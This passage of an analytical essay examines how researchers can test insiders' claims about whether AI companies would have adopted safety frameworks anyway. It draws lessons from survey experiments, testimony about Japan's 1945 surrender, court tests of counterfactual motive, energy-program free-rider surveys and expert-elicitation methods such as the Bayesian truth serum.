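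A second test used a website where people lend money to small borrowers and a sponsor sometimes matches the loans. Workers recruited online judged borrowers' profiles with and without matching. The website then ran an experiment that randomly varied which borrowers had a match. The corrected estimates again came close to the experimental result.

The method can work even when the influence was present in every case, as is roughly true of AI summits. Using only sales at 75 cents, Bernheim and colleagues could still predict the effect of a lower price very accurately. Their prediction using only sales at 25 cents was reasonable but less accurate. People's answers about the higher price went beyond the range of their answers about the lower one, so the researchers had fewer real sales from which to learn what those answers meant.

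The method depends on the relationship between answers and choices being the same with and without the influence. Bernheim and colleagues don't claim that this is generally true. They expect the method to work best when researchers can describe the situation fully, respondents can picture the real decision, and respondents are similar to the decision-makers but are not the same people.

AI safeguards meet these conditions poorly. Only about a dozen companies have published frameworks, so there are few real decisions from which to estimate β. An outsider would also struggle to picture a confidential board discussion. And if executives exaggerate more when a bill is pending, a correction estimated when no bill is pending will be wrong when people most want to use it. The method looks more promising for smaller decisions that many companies make often, such as whether to let an outside group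 test a new model.

### What separates accurate reports from inaccurate ones

The Nairobi study is the most useful for finding a pattern, because the same women answered one question very accurately and another very inaccurately. The difference has to do with what the interviewers asked, since dishonesty, poor memory or a lack of schooling can't easily explain it.

People may answer accurately when they have recently seen something close to the situation they are asked to imagine, which would explain most of the results. The middle column of the table gives a judgment of whether they had in each case.

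| What people estimated | Had they seen anything like the missing situation? | How accurate they were |
|---|---|---|
| Their own ratings without a short video (Mueller and Gaus) | Yes, a few minutes earlier | Close on average |
| Extra spending from a tax rebate (Parker and Souleles) | Yes, in months without a rebate | Close on average, and informative about who spent more |
| How many similar women ran a business, with and without a program (Brudevold-Newman and colleagues) | Probably, among their neighbors | Within 0.4 and 2.3 points |
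| Their own chance of running a business without the program (Brudevold-Newman and colleagues) | Only before the program, when they were younger | At least 12 points too high in the franchise group |
| Whether job training had helped (Smith and colleagues) | Only before the program, when many had unusually low incomes | Little relationship with the estimated effects |
| How much a $50,000 grant changes the size of a firm (McKenzie) | Losers had not, and winners had only before the grant | Both winners and losers overestimated it |

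The wording of the question also seems to matter, since "Did it help?" doesn't specify an outcome or a date. In Nairobi, the two programs had raised women's weekly incomes by 30% and 56% when interviewers visited after 7 to 10 months. By the second visit, the income gains had disappeared, although more of the women were still running businesses. A woman asked then whether the program had helped could truthfully have said yes or no. But precise questions aren't enough, because McKenzie asked for exact numbers of employees and still got large errors.

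This pattern rests on a handful of studies, and patterns are easier to find after seeing the results than to predict. Elapsed time alone doesn't explain the results, because the women in Nairobi estimated the average effects accurately 14 to 22 months after the programs, while the job trainees did poorly after about 18 months.

### From many households to one board

A lab insider is in a worse position than most of these respondents to judge what would have happened otherwise. A household decides what to spend every week and can notice how much it spends in a month without a rebate. A board adopts its first safety framework only once, as a group, and nobody at the company has seen what it would have done that autumn without the summit.

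For that reason, the question that worked in Nairobi may not work for AI companies. An interviewer could ask a manager to imagine ten companies like hers that received a minister's request and ten that did not. The women in Nairobi probably knew real people in both of the groups they were asked about, but the manager would have to invent the companies, so her answers would mostly reflect her general beliefs about how companies respond to governments.

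Averaging also helps much less when few people answer. Individual mistakes partly cancel out across hundreds of answers, but the average of even ten can be far off. In one of Mueller and Gaus's trials, the ten viewers' answers implied that the video had taught them nothing, while the comparison group implied a gain of a full point. Chance may explain much of that gap. An interviewer studying a company's framework may have only three or four informed answers to average.

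Most of the people in these experiments also had little to gain from either answer. Their errors are the kind honest people make, so an insider whose answer could affect their reputation or a bill may well be less accurate.

Insiders' answers should be more reliable when their company has made a similar decision many times, under different conditions. Suppose a lab has released eight models, and a government institute asked to test five of them before release. The head of testing can describe what the lab did with the other three. This comparison isn't an experiment, because the institute may have picked the five riskiest models. But if the lab ran the same tests on all eight, she can base her claim that it would have tested the five anyway on having seen it run those tests without a request from the institute.

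## Similar testimony in history and in court

Historians and courts often have to decide what one person or a small group would have done, using only surviving documents and the testimony of a few witnesses who have a stake in the answer. Historians have argued for decades over one such judgment, about Japan's surrender in 1945.

### What Japan's leaders told the Bombing Survey

Japan surrendered in mid-August 1945, within days of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet Union's declaration of war. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team of civilians and officers that the government set up to study the effects of bombing, went to Tokyo that September. The Survey concluded in *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by the end of 1945, and "in all probability" before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet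 attack or any plan to invade.

This counterfactual claim is unusually precise. It gives two deadlines, each with a degree of confidence, and it removes three pressures together while leaving the naval blockade and the conventional bombing in place. The earlier deadline is the date American forces were due to invade Kyushu.

The Survey's staff questioned more than 700 Japanese officials, but the decision to surrender lay with Emperor Hirohito and the six members of the Supreme War Direction Council. On the night of 9 August, after both atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, the council was still evenly divided over the terms the Allies had set out in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July.

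| Council member | Office | Position on the Allied terms, 9 August | Did the Survey question him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki | Prime minister | Accept, if the emperor keeps his legal position | Yes |
| Togo | Foreign minister | Accept, if the emperor keeps his legal position | No, awaiting trial |
| Yonai | Navy minister | Accept, if the emperor keeps his legal position | Yes |
| Anami | War minister | Accept only with further conditions, such as no occupation | No, killed himself in August |
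| Umezu | Army chief of staff | Accept only with further conditions, such as no occupation | Yes |
| Toyoda | Navy chief of staff | Accept only with further conditions, such as no occupation | Yes |

Hirohito broke the tie in favor of accepting. The Survey's staff did not interview him, reasoning that other people had already described and corroborated what he did. They also thought the missing witnesses would not have changed the general picture.

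That may be right about what happened in August, but it is doubtful as an account of what would have happened otherwise. Anami could have brought down the government by resigning, and the Survey's report concedes that his reasons for not obstructing the peace moves would have been an interesting line of inquiry. Nobody asked the emperor, whose decision settled the matter, when he would have stepped in without the bombs.

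The questions also covered less than the conclusion did. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japanese War Plans and Peace Moves* (1945) is the transcript of Admiral Toyoda's interrogation that November. Major General Orvil Anderson, an Army airman, asked him to rank three influences on the decision to surrender: the air attacks on Japan, the surface invasions, and the threat of further advances. Anderson did not list the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack separately. Toyoda credited the bombing together with the defeat at Okinawa.

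Anderson kept asking about the air attacks. Toyoda told him that the council had never treated them as a separate question, and that the raids had hurt morale less than the leaders had feared. Anderson then asked what effect many more months of bombing would have had. Toyoda replied that Japan could not have continued the war, because aircraft production was falling and he could not see where enough aviation fuel would come from after September.

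This answer supports the Survey's conclusion less than it seems to, because a country unable to fight on might still not surrender by a certain date. Toyoda himself had seen the production figures, yet on 14 August he still wanted either to ask the Allies for a clearer answer or to continue the war.

Three days later, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie asked Navy Minister Yonai when the navy's leaders would have moved to end the war if they had been free to decide alone. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japanese War Planning* (1945), Yonai named the month in which the war began and then the loss of the island of Saipan in 1944. He said he didn't know whether such a proposal would have succeeded, because that depended on the enemy. Nobody at the session asked him about the atomic bombs, and the counterfactual question he did answer was about a Japan in which the army had no say.

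The testimony closest to the Survey's conclusion came from Koichi Kido, the emperor's chief political adviser. According to the 6th Bomb Group, a veterans' website, Kido said that the leaders decided in early June to seek a way out. The site also quotes him as saying, "I personally think that the war would have ended prior to 1 November." The date suggests that the Americans proposed it to him.

### Why critics reject the conclusion

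In *Ending the War with Japan* (1995), Robert Newman compared the Survey's conclusion with its interrogations and argued that most of the testimony pointed to a longer war. He cited Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, who said when an interrogator pressed him for an estimate that the war would probably have lasted all year without the atomic bomb.

The 6th Bomb Group, whose members flew B-29s, quotes a different remark by Konoe, that prolonged bombing by B-29s brought about the determination to make peace. The two remarks don't conflict, because the first is about when the war would have ended and the second is about why the leaders wanted it to end. A reader who saw only the second might think Konoe supported the Survey.

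Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, objects more generally that surrender is a political act, and that leaders who fear disgrace or punishment may put it off long after the facts should have convinced them. His epigraph, from another of the Survey's reports, makes the same point. Even the strongest evidence that Japan was beaten therefore can't establish when it would have surrendered.

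Toyoda, for example, thought that Japan was almost out of aviation fuel. Bernstein cites a later Survey report that put the stock at 1.156 million barrels on 1 July 1945 and estimated that 10,000 suicide flights against an invasion would need at most 50,000. Investigators could find only 316,000 barrels, but even that was six times what the flights would need. Bernstein warns that nobody knows how much of the fuel could have reached the airfields. If Toyoda was wrong about the stock, his mistake could still have pushed him toward peace, so an interviewer has to establish both what was true and what the witness believed at the time.

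Gian Gentile criticizes the people who asked the questions. The title of Gentile's 1998 Stanford dissertation, *Advocacy or Assessment*, expresses the charge. A later monograph, *Investigating Oneself*, contrasts the Survey with a study of the 1991 Gulf War, in which the analysts guided the airmen instead of letting the airmen steer them. According to the foreword to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogations of Japanese Officials*, the original purpose of these naval interviews was to gather evidence on the role of air power. Anderson and Ofstie knew that the findings would affect the future of their services.

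Bernstein supervised Gentile, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between strangers. Newman's agreement with Bernstein is stronger evidence because the two differ about the bomb. Newman defended its use, while Bernstein thinks that softer surrender terms and the Soviet attack, along with the blockade and bombing, might well have ended the war before November. Bernstein disputes the Survey's certainty that Japan would have surrendered with all three pressures removed.

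The witnesses also had a personal stake in their testimony. In late 1945, the Allies were preparing to try Japanese leaders as war criminals. An official who told the Americans that he had been working for peace since the spring was helping his own case, whether or not the claim was true.

### What defenders of the conclusion reply

The historian Gar Alperovitz, a leading critic of the bombing, argued that Japan was "on the verge of surrender", and Air Force Magazine's *Japan's Last Ditch Force* (2020) complains that historians like him are fond of quoting the Survey. Defenders of the Survey can point to more than Kido's opinion, since its report also describes what Japan's leaders did before Hiroshima. Suzuki ordered a study of whether Japan could fight on, and its author concluded in May that it could not. In June, the emperor told the council that it needed a plan to end the war at once.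 In July, he secretly instructed Konoe, whom the government hoped to send to Moscow, to accept any terms he could get.

The cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, also told the Survey that Suzuki and Togo had planned to approach the United States directly if Moscow refused to mediate. This is the most useful item because it describes a way the war could have ended without the bombs, though the army might not have allowed it.

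Edward Fuller, whom Bernstein was answering, argues from economic data that the blockade would probably have forced Japan to surrender before the invasion. He considers it a logical fallacy to settle the question with officials' statements. Bernstein replies that historians need those statements, because the data show what Japan's leaders faced but not how they would have reacted. He is right about that, and his complaint against the Survey doesn't require him to reject testimony. The leaders' accounts are good evidence that half of the council wanted peace by June, but poor evidence for the Survey's claim that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by December.

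The three-to-three vote can support both sides. The Survey's report emphasizes that the atomic bombs "changed no votes" on the council, which makes them look unnecessary. But if two bombs and a Soviet invasion couldn't move Anami, Umezu and Toyoda, it is hard to see why a few more months of ordinary bombing would have. The report also concedes that Hiroshima helped the prime minister bring in the emperor to override them. Anyone who argues that Japan would have surrendered without the bomb has to explain what else would have given him that opportunity. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* argues that the Soviet attack mattered more than Hiroshima, but the Survey claims Japan would have surrendered without the Soviet attack too.

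Statements from the time can settle some of these disputes, but they are not always candid. At a council meeting on 6 June 1945, with several other officials in the room, no one suggested asking for peace. Toyoda explained that it was difficult for any one member to do so in front of so many people. Suzuki was publicly demanding a greater war effort while he looked for a way to negotiate. A historian who trusted the minutes over the later interviews would have missed the peace party. Company minutes can be just as guarded, especially when their writers expect lawyers to read them.

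### Tapes against memoirs

Americans revised their memories too. Dwight Eisenhower sometimes claimed that he had told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in July 1945 that the atomic bombing was unnecessary. Bernstein found no evidence for this from that year, and Stimson's diary describes the conversation very differently. Admiral Chester Nimitz condemned the bombing after the war, but he had been eager to recommend using more atomic bombs once the second had been dropped.

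The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 allows a stricter check, because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded most of his meetings with his advisers. Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's former historian, compared the recordings with the participants' accounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012). Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published after his death, portrays him as consistently opposed to attacking Cuba. But on the tapes he often argues for tougher action, and on the first day he asks whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext.

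The memoir also left out a deal in which the president privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had edited the explicit deal out of the book. On the tapes, the president keeps arguing for such a trade, while most of his advisers resist.

But even complete recordings of a meeting don't show what would have happened next. In 1987, former Secretary of State Dean Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared to accept a public trade through the United Nations if the private offer failed. The tapes make this believable, since Kennedy was leaning that way, but they can't prove he would have gone through with it. They also don't include Robert Kennedy's crucial talk with the Soviet ambassador in another building. An AI company's records have the same kind of gap wherever people talked by phone.

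### When an employer says it would have done the same

Unlike historians, judges have to decide the question before them, so courts need a rule for cases the evidence doesn't settle. One such rule comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to renew the contract of Fred Doyle, a teacher without tenure. Doyle had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and the Constitution protected that disclosure as free speech. He had also made obscene gestures at two students. The board gave both incidents as reasons.

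The US Supreme Court set out a two-step test. The employee must first prove that the protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then avoid liability by proving, on the balance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The lower court had stopped after the first step. The justices objected that this would leave a weak teacher who made a protected phone call better off than if he had kept quiet. When the case went back, the courts found that the board would have let Doyle go anyway.

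Under the second step, the employer loses if the answer is unclear. In a later labor case, the Supreme Court explained that this was fair because the employer had created the uncertainty by acting on an illegal motive. But the rule doesn't make anyone's answer more accurate. The employer also controls the files and the witnesses, so it may be able to assemble a convincing story more easily than the employee can.

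An AI company that responds to a minister has done nothing wrong, so a researcher has no reason to resolve every doubt against it. The researcher can still expect anyone who makes a counterfactual claim to support it. A company that claims it would have published its safety policy anyway should be able to produce the draft, the budget or the board's timetable. A minister who claims that her request was decisive should be able to show that the company had previously refused or stalled. If neither has such evidence, the researcher should call the question unresolved rather than decide it in favour of either side.

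The same question came up in a sex-discrimination case, *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, and had helped win a large government contract. The firm put her candidacy on hold. Some partners had complained that she was harsh with staff, which would have been a lawful reason for the delay. But one had written that she needed "a course at charm school", and another advised her to dress and talk more femininely.

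The main opinion, by Justice William Brennan for four of the nine justices, held that the firm had to prove that its lawful reason, standing alone, would have led it to the same decision. The firm could not rely on a good reason that it thought of later, or on one that had played only some part at the time. Borrowing from an earlier case, Brennan wrote that showing a decision would have been *justified* is not the same as showing that it would have been *made*. He expected the employer to produce some objective evidence in most cases.

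Justice Byron White agreed with the result but not with that last expectation. He thought it should be enough that the lawful reason was ample and the employer credibly testified that it would have acted on that reason alone. Three dissenters wanted the burden of proof to stay with the employee throughout. The trial judge eventually found that the firm had not proved its case, so Hopkins won and the firm had to make her a partner.

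In 1991, Congress changed the rule for cases like hers. An employer now breaks the law if sex was a motivating factor, even if it would have made the same decision anyway. Proving that it would have done so only limits what the employee can recover. The new rule separates two findings that *Mt. Healthy* combines: whether an influence played a part and whether it changed the result.

When a lab employee justifies a safeguard as good practice, an interviewer can apply Brennan's distinction by asking who at the company gave that reason before the minister's request, and what the company did about it. White's objection is a fair warning against insisting on written records, since a small company may have decided things in conversation and written nothing down. Credible testimony still counts in that case, but the researcher has to judge whether it is credible, which White would have left to the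 court.

### When a patient says she would have refused

In medical cases, the person answering the counterfactual question has usually been injured. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon, William Spence, operated on his back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%. Canterbury became partly paralyzed after the operation and a fall from his hospital bed. To win damages for the failure to warn, a patient like Canterbury has to show that he would have refused the operation if he had known of the risk.

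In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington considered how to decide whether a patient would have agreed to treatment if warned of its danger. It chose to ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with proper information, rather than rely on the patient's own answer. The court reasoned that his answer would be hardly more than a guess, colored by the fact that the undisclosed danger had come true. A rule that depended on his credibility would put the doctor at the mercy of the patient's "hindsight and bitterness". The patient can still testify, but his testimony should not dominate the finding.

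The objection to the prudent-person test is that patients have a right to be unusual. Someone may dread paralysis so much that she would live with severe back pain to avoid a tiny risk of it. Under the test, she loses her case if most people would have accepted the operation, even though she would have refused. Oklahoma's highest court rejected the test for that reason in *Scott v. Bradford* (1979) and asked instead what the actual patient would have done.

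The equivalent for AI is to ask what a typical developer in the company's position would have done. Like the Nairobi question about other women, this checks an insider who is too sure of her own case. But the Oklahoma court's objection is even stronger here, because several of the companies with frameworks were founded by people with strong and unusual views about safety, and what other developers would do on average may be a poor guide to what one of these companies would have done.

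Under section 5D(3) of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, a court must decide "subjectively in the light of all relevant circumstances" what an injured person would have done. However, it can't admit anything the person said about this after the injury, except so far as the statement is against his or her own interest. An official review led by the judge David Ipp had recommended excluding such testimony because of the influence of hindsight and self-interest.

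The rule still allows a good deal of evidence. A patient's lawyer can show that she had turned down a similar operation, had repeatedly asked the surgeon about risks, or had told her sister beforehand that she would never take a chance with her spine. An interviewer can similarly ask what the company had done about earlier requests and what it was saying in August 2023, before anyone knew the outcome.

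The exclusion is still hard on honest claimants, because the same Act requires the injured person to prove what caused the harm. A patient who decided quickly and told nobody may have no evidence except her own word, which the court won't hear. A researcher has less reason to be so strict. She has no jury that emotional testimony might sway, and she can record a self-serving answer and give it little weight instead of discarding it.

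The exception for statements against interest would also mislead a researcher who used it to count opinions. Suppose she interviews 20 lab employees who all gain from saying that their company needed no outside push. Ten believe that and say so. The other ten believe the company did need a push, but only four admit it. If she discards every answer that helps the speaker, only those four remain, and she would report that 100% of employees think the company needed a push, when the true share is half. If she counts all 14 answers, she gets 29%, which is also wrong because it leaves out the six who kept quiet, and she can't learn their opinions from the answers she has.

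## Questions and protocols that reduce error

An interviewer can often get a better answer by changing the question. Evaluators of energy-efficiency programs routinely ask "Would you have done it anyway?", and regulators use the answers to decide whether to continue a program and how much credit to give the utility for the savings.

*Not adding up* (Froio, Kumar and Felder, 2020) reviewed 120 evaluations from 2006 to 2018 and found that most estimates of free riders came from surveys. The evaluation framework of the Pennsylvania PUC (2026), the state's utility regulator, still has a section on acceptable ways to do this survey research.

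Wide use doesn't show that the surveys work. Froio and colleagues found a clear gap between the published guidelines and what evaluators did in the field, and they prefer experiments or close substitutes. Nobody can run such an experiment on a dozen AI companies, so researchers who study those companies need the guidelines more than most energy evaluators do.

### Events first, hypotheticals later

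Violette and Rathbun collect these guidelines in their chapter of the US Department of Energy's Uniform Methods Project. They advise evaluators to start by finding the person who made the decision. That person may say that a contractor's advice mattered most, without knowing that the program had trained the contractor, so evaluators often interview contractors too. Similarly, a chief executive may say that he published a safety policy on his lawyers' advice. The lawyers may have given that advice because of a bill, and only they can confirm that.

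The interviewer should next help the person recall the order of events, before asking anything hypothetical. The interviewer can ask a policy lead when she first saw a draft, who objected to it, and when she first heard of the minister's request. If the board approved the text before anyone at the company expected a request, the request can't explain the approval. The policy lead may also correct her account once she has put the dates in order.

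Violette and Rathbun recommend asking several questions instead of one, so that a single misunderstanding can't decide the result. Some should test other explanations. A customer may have bought an efficient boiler because the old one broke down, and a lab may have published a policy because a rival did. An interviewer can ask whether anyone at the lab circulated the rival's policy, and whether the lab's own draft changed afterwards. A "yes" to both makes that explanation more plausible, and the drafts can confirm it.

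When two answers conflict, the interviewer should point this out during the interview, because an analyst who discovers the conflict weeks later can only guess what the person meant. For example, a manager might say that the minister's request was extremely important and also that the company would certainly have published the same policy that month. She may mean that the request was important to the company's relations with the government.

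Questions should be worded neutrally, and a mix of open and closed questions lets people explain themselves while giving analysts comparable answers. In Illinois, the protocol for household programs puts the free-rider questions near the start of the survey, before questions about satisfaction. The same order may help in interviews about AI safeguards, because a manager who has just praised her company's framework may find it harder to say that the company needed outside pressure to act.

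Evaluators also test their questions first, ideally by asking trial respondents to explain how and why they arrived at each answer. This can reveal that people understand "without the program" in different ways. A researcher with only ten insiders shouldn't use any of them for the trial, but she could try the questions on someone from a company outside the study.

### How soon to ask

Violette and Rathbun advise interviewing people as soon as possible after they install the equipment, before they forget why they did it. An early interview misses later effects, such as further improvements that the program inspired, so they suggest a separate survey for those. A researcher studying a safety framework could likewise ask about the decision within weeks of the framework's publication, then ask a year later whether the company still follows it.

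Summit Blue Consulting's *Custom Projects Attribution Study* (2008) illustrates the problem with delay. Two Ontario gas utilities, Enbridge and Union Gas, had hired the consultancy to find out how many of their business customers were free riders. Its staff conducted interviews in the winter of 2007–2008 about projects that customers had completed between late 2006 and the autumn of 2007, some of which may have begun as early as 2004. The consultants warned that key people might have forgotten details or left the company, and thought this more likely to inflate the number of free riders than to reduce it. They did not measure the error, but the direction they expected fits Peters and McRae's argument that people come to regard a program's ideas as their own.

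In the Union Gas sample, 52 people answered for 77 projects, so some had to remember several decisions at once. An AI policy lead who worked on a White House pledge, a minister's request and a bill in the same year could easily confuse the three.

The four interviewers used exact wording for the questions that affected the score, but otherwise let the conversation run freely and probed for details. Summit Blue Consulting acknowledged that this made some differences between interviewers inevitable, though its staff looked for signs of interviewer bias and found no pattern. The same mix of fixed wording and open conversation suits a lab interview, because nobody can write a script in advance to fit how a particular board works.

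### One customer, several scores

Evaluators must turn a set of answers into a number, and the rule they choose can matter as much as the answers. Violette and Rathbun describe the three scores Illinois uses for nonresidential programs. Each runs from 0, for a customer who isn't a free rider, to 1, for a complete free rider.

Suppose a customer rates the most important part of the program 8 out of 10 (P in the formulas) and the most important other factor 9 (N). She gives 40 of 100 points to the program and 60 to everything else. She rates the likelihood that she would have done the same without the program 7 out of 10.

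| Score | Formula | This customer |
|---|---|---|
| Program components | 1 − P/10, or 1 − P/(P + N) | 0.20, or 0.53 |
| Program influence | 1 − (program's points)/100 | 0.60 |
| No program | Likelihood without the program/10 | 0.70 |

Illinois lets the evaluator choose either formula for the program components score. Violette and Rathbun don't give the rule for combining the three scores, so this example assumes a simple average. The customer's free-ridership score is then 0.50 under one formula and 0.61 under the other. If customers like her had saved 10 million kilowatt-hours, the program would get credit for 5 million or 3.9 million, depending only on which formula the evaluator chose.

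The formulas differ because 1 − P/10 leaves out the other factors. A customer who gives everything a 10 scores 0 under that formula and 0.5 under the alternative.

Only the no-program score, which comes from the likelihood question, measures what would have happened otherwise. An influence can be important without changing the outcome, or small and still decisive, so averaging this score with those for importance and credit gives a number with no clear meaning. For AI safeguards, a researcher should use the likelihood question to estimate the probability that the safeguard would have happened anyway, and use the answers about importance and credit to decide what to ask next.

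Another scoring method relies more on facts. Violette and Rathbun reproduce a table that assigns a score to each pattern of yes-or-no answers:

- A customer who had already ordered or installed the equipment, and would have done so without the program, scores 100%.
- One who hadn't ordered it, but would have installed all of the same equipment, was planning to do so soon and had the money in the budget, scores 50%.
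- With either the plan or the budget missing, the score falls to 25%.
- With both missing, it falls to 0%, even though the customer still says she would have installed everything.

The table sensibly gives little weight to "I would have done it" unless the person had started to act on it. But the percentages are somewhat arbitrary, as Violette and Rathbun point out. Nothing shows that a customer with a plan and a budget would have gone ahead exactly half the time. They recommend testing how much the result changes under other reasonable scores, and checking whether different evaluators score the same answers the same way.

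In part of its calculation, Summit Blue Consulting gave customers' ratings of the program's importance three times the weight of scores for their earlier plans and the program's influence. It estimated that 48% of the savings in its sample came from free riders, with 41% at Enbridge and 54% at Union Gas. For commercial building retrofits, the figures were 12% at Enbridge and 59% at Union Gas. The consultants advised the utilities to rely on their overall figures, because the figures for each sector came from smaller samples and were less stable when the scoring changed. They designed the sample to give 90% confidence of coming within 10% of the true average, but that margin accounts only for chance differences in who was sampled. If everyone misremembered in the same direction, a larger sample would narrow the margin without correcting the error.

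### When people don't know

Evaluators should decide how to treat "don't know" before they see any answers. Otherwise they can choose the treatment that gives the result they want, perhaps without noticing.

Violette and Rathbun describe how the Energy Trust of Oregon, which runs efficiency programs, handles "don't know" answers. Its score adds two parts, each between 0 and 0.5. One part depends on what the customer would have done without the program, and the other on how much the program influenced her. If she doesn't know what she would have done, she gets two scores, one using 0 for that part and one using 0.5. A customer with 0.2 for influence would therefore score both 0.2 and 0.7. A customer who can't answer either part gets no score. The Energy Trust reports a low average, a high average and the midpoint.

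This rule is useful for AI companies because it shows how much the insiders don't know. Suppose four of ten insiders put the probability that the safeguard would have happened anyway at 0.8, and six say they don't know. If the analyst drops the six, the average is 0.8. If each of the six could instead have any value from 0 to 1, the average ranges from 0.32 to 0.92, which is a much fairer description of what the interviews found.

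A 2005 evaluation shows how to get a range from each person. The evaluators first gave large commercial customers a summary of the equipment those customers had installed. They asked whether the customers would have made any of the savings without the program, then what the lowest and highest reasonable shares were, and then where between those limits the true figure probably lay. A lab insider could similarly look at a dated list of drafts and meetings before giving a number, provided the list leaves out the researcher's own theory.

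### California's method for large projects

California's large industrial projects resemble AI safeguards more closely than household rebates do, because each project is different and few companies are comparable. A working group for the state's utility regulator concluded that experiments and other alternatives to self-reports were generally not feasible for these projects. Its method, which had evolved over more than 15 years, relies entirely on self-reports, but evaluators check them more thoroughly when more savings are at stake. Violette and Rathbun describe three levels of checking.

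For an ordinary project, evaluators read the program's file and ask the decision-maker a core set of questions. The file may contain a letter about what the customer was planning before the rebate, or a calculation of how quickly the equipment would pay for itself with and without the rebate. Evaluators also interview the equipment vendor if the customer says the vendor strongly influenced the decision, and the utility's staff if one of them handled the account.

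Evaluators ask more questions about projects with moderately high savings, and they also interview the utility's and the program's staff. If the decision-maker says a financial calculation was important, for example, the evaluator asks what return the company normally requires and why this project met the standard. A company that normally rejects investments with a payback longer than two years probably needed the rebate if the project would have taken four years to pay back without it.

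The largest and most complex projects, about 10–20% of the total, are evaluated most thoroughly. Evaluators research what is normal in the industry and talk to other employees of the same company, sometimes in other states. They also consult vendors' experts in states where the company has installed the same equipment, sometimes without a rebate. They then assemble the evidence into a consistent account of the decision that supports the score.

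A researcher could divide AI safeguards in the same way. A company's decision to add a paragraph to a model's documentation might deserve one interview and a look at the earlier version. Its first safety framework deserves interviews with the board, the testing team, the lawyers and the officials who dealt with them. The comparison with other states is also worth copying. If a law requires a company to test only some of its products, the researcher can ask what the company does with the others.

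A consistent account can still be wrong, because people remember events as more orderly than they were. Before choosing a score, the researcher should also write the best account she can for the opposite conclusion and see which facts it fails to explain.

### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Other researchers have developed procedures, called *structured elicitation*, for getting judgments from small groups of experts. One of these, the IDEA protocol, is named for its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates, usually without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ but don't have to agree. Each expert then privately gives a revised estimate, and the facilitator combines them, often by taking the average.

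In the earlier example, a researcher, a policy lead and a chief executive each knew something the others didn't. Suppose they first estimate the probability that the company would have published by November anyway at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. In the discussion, the policy lead learns that the tests were nearly ready in August, and the researcher learns that the board had no plan to discuss them before spring. Their second estimates might be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. These are closer because the three now share facts, and each person can point to the fact that changed their estimate.

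Ten people are plenty for the IDEA protocol, and nobody has to know the right answer. But without a known answer, the facilitator can't tell whether the group has moved toward the truth or toward a confident colleague's mistake. The risk of a shared mistake is greater at a company, where a researcher may hesitate to contradict her chief executive in front of him. Letting her revise her answer privately helps only if she trusts that it will stay private. The facilitator should take a full statement from each person before the meeting and keep it, since the discussion may change what they remember. Circulating anonymous written reasons may also be better than putting a manager and her staff in the same room.

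### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Along with the question of interest, the experts answer about ten others whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question they give a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. If an expert judges her uncertainty well, about nine in ten of her ranges should contain the truth. If only four in ten do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since an expert whose ranges really were 90% reliable would do that badly by chance only about once in 7,000 times. The method also favors narrow ranges, so an expert can't score well by making her ranges so wide that they are bound to contain the truth.

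The method works with ten respondents, even if the question of interest is never answered, but the analyst needs good test questions. For a safety framework, she could take them from records that the insiders haven't seen recently. She could ask how many days passed between the first draft and the published version, how many people commented on it, and how many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by the deadline.

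Such questions test memory and overconfidence, but someone who remembers well and isn't overconfident can still be bad at imagining 2023 without a summit. They also don't show whether someone will slant his other answers. An executive gains nothing by lying about the number of days between drafts, so he may answer all ten questions honestly, be given a high weight, and then slant the one answer that matters to him.

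### Hiding what the study is about

The Qualitative Impact Protocol, which researchers at the University of Bath developed for aid projects, is designed to stop people from giving the answer an interviewer seems to want. Interviewers ask households how things such as their income or diet have changed over a period, and why. Neither the households nor the interviewers know which project the study evaluates. An analyst who does know then marks which explanations mention the project, which describe something it was meant to achieve, and which name other causes.

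A researcher studying the Bletchley summit's influence could hire an interviewer to ask ten lab employees how their company's release procedures changed between January 2023 and June 2024. If six mention the summit unprompted, that is better evidence of its influence than if six say yes when asked, "Did the summit matter?" It isn't proof, because people tend to name famous events as causes. If nobody mentions the summit, it may still have influenced those procedures through a manager or lawyer whom they do mention.

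Hiding the study's subject is harder in this field than in a village with several aid projects, because policy staff will probably guess it and may look up who is paying for the study. Participants should know that the interviewer is holding something back, and should learn the purpose afterwards in time to withdraw. The protocol works with ten people and no known answer, but it produces a list of causes, not a probability, so it is a good way to start an interview but covers only the first half.

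### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The economist Drazen Prelec devised the Bayesian truth serum to reward honesty on questions where nobody can check the answer. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

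> Score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share the group predicted would give it)

The reasoning is that people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do. If a manager privately believes that her company needed a push, she should expect that belief to be more common among her colleagues than they predict. She should therefore expect an honest answer to be the most likely to earn points.

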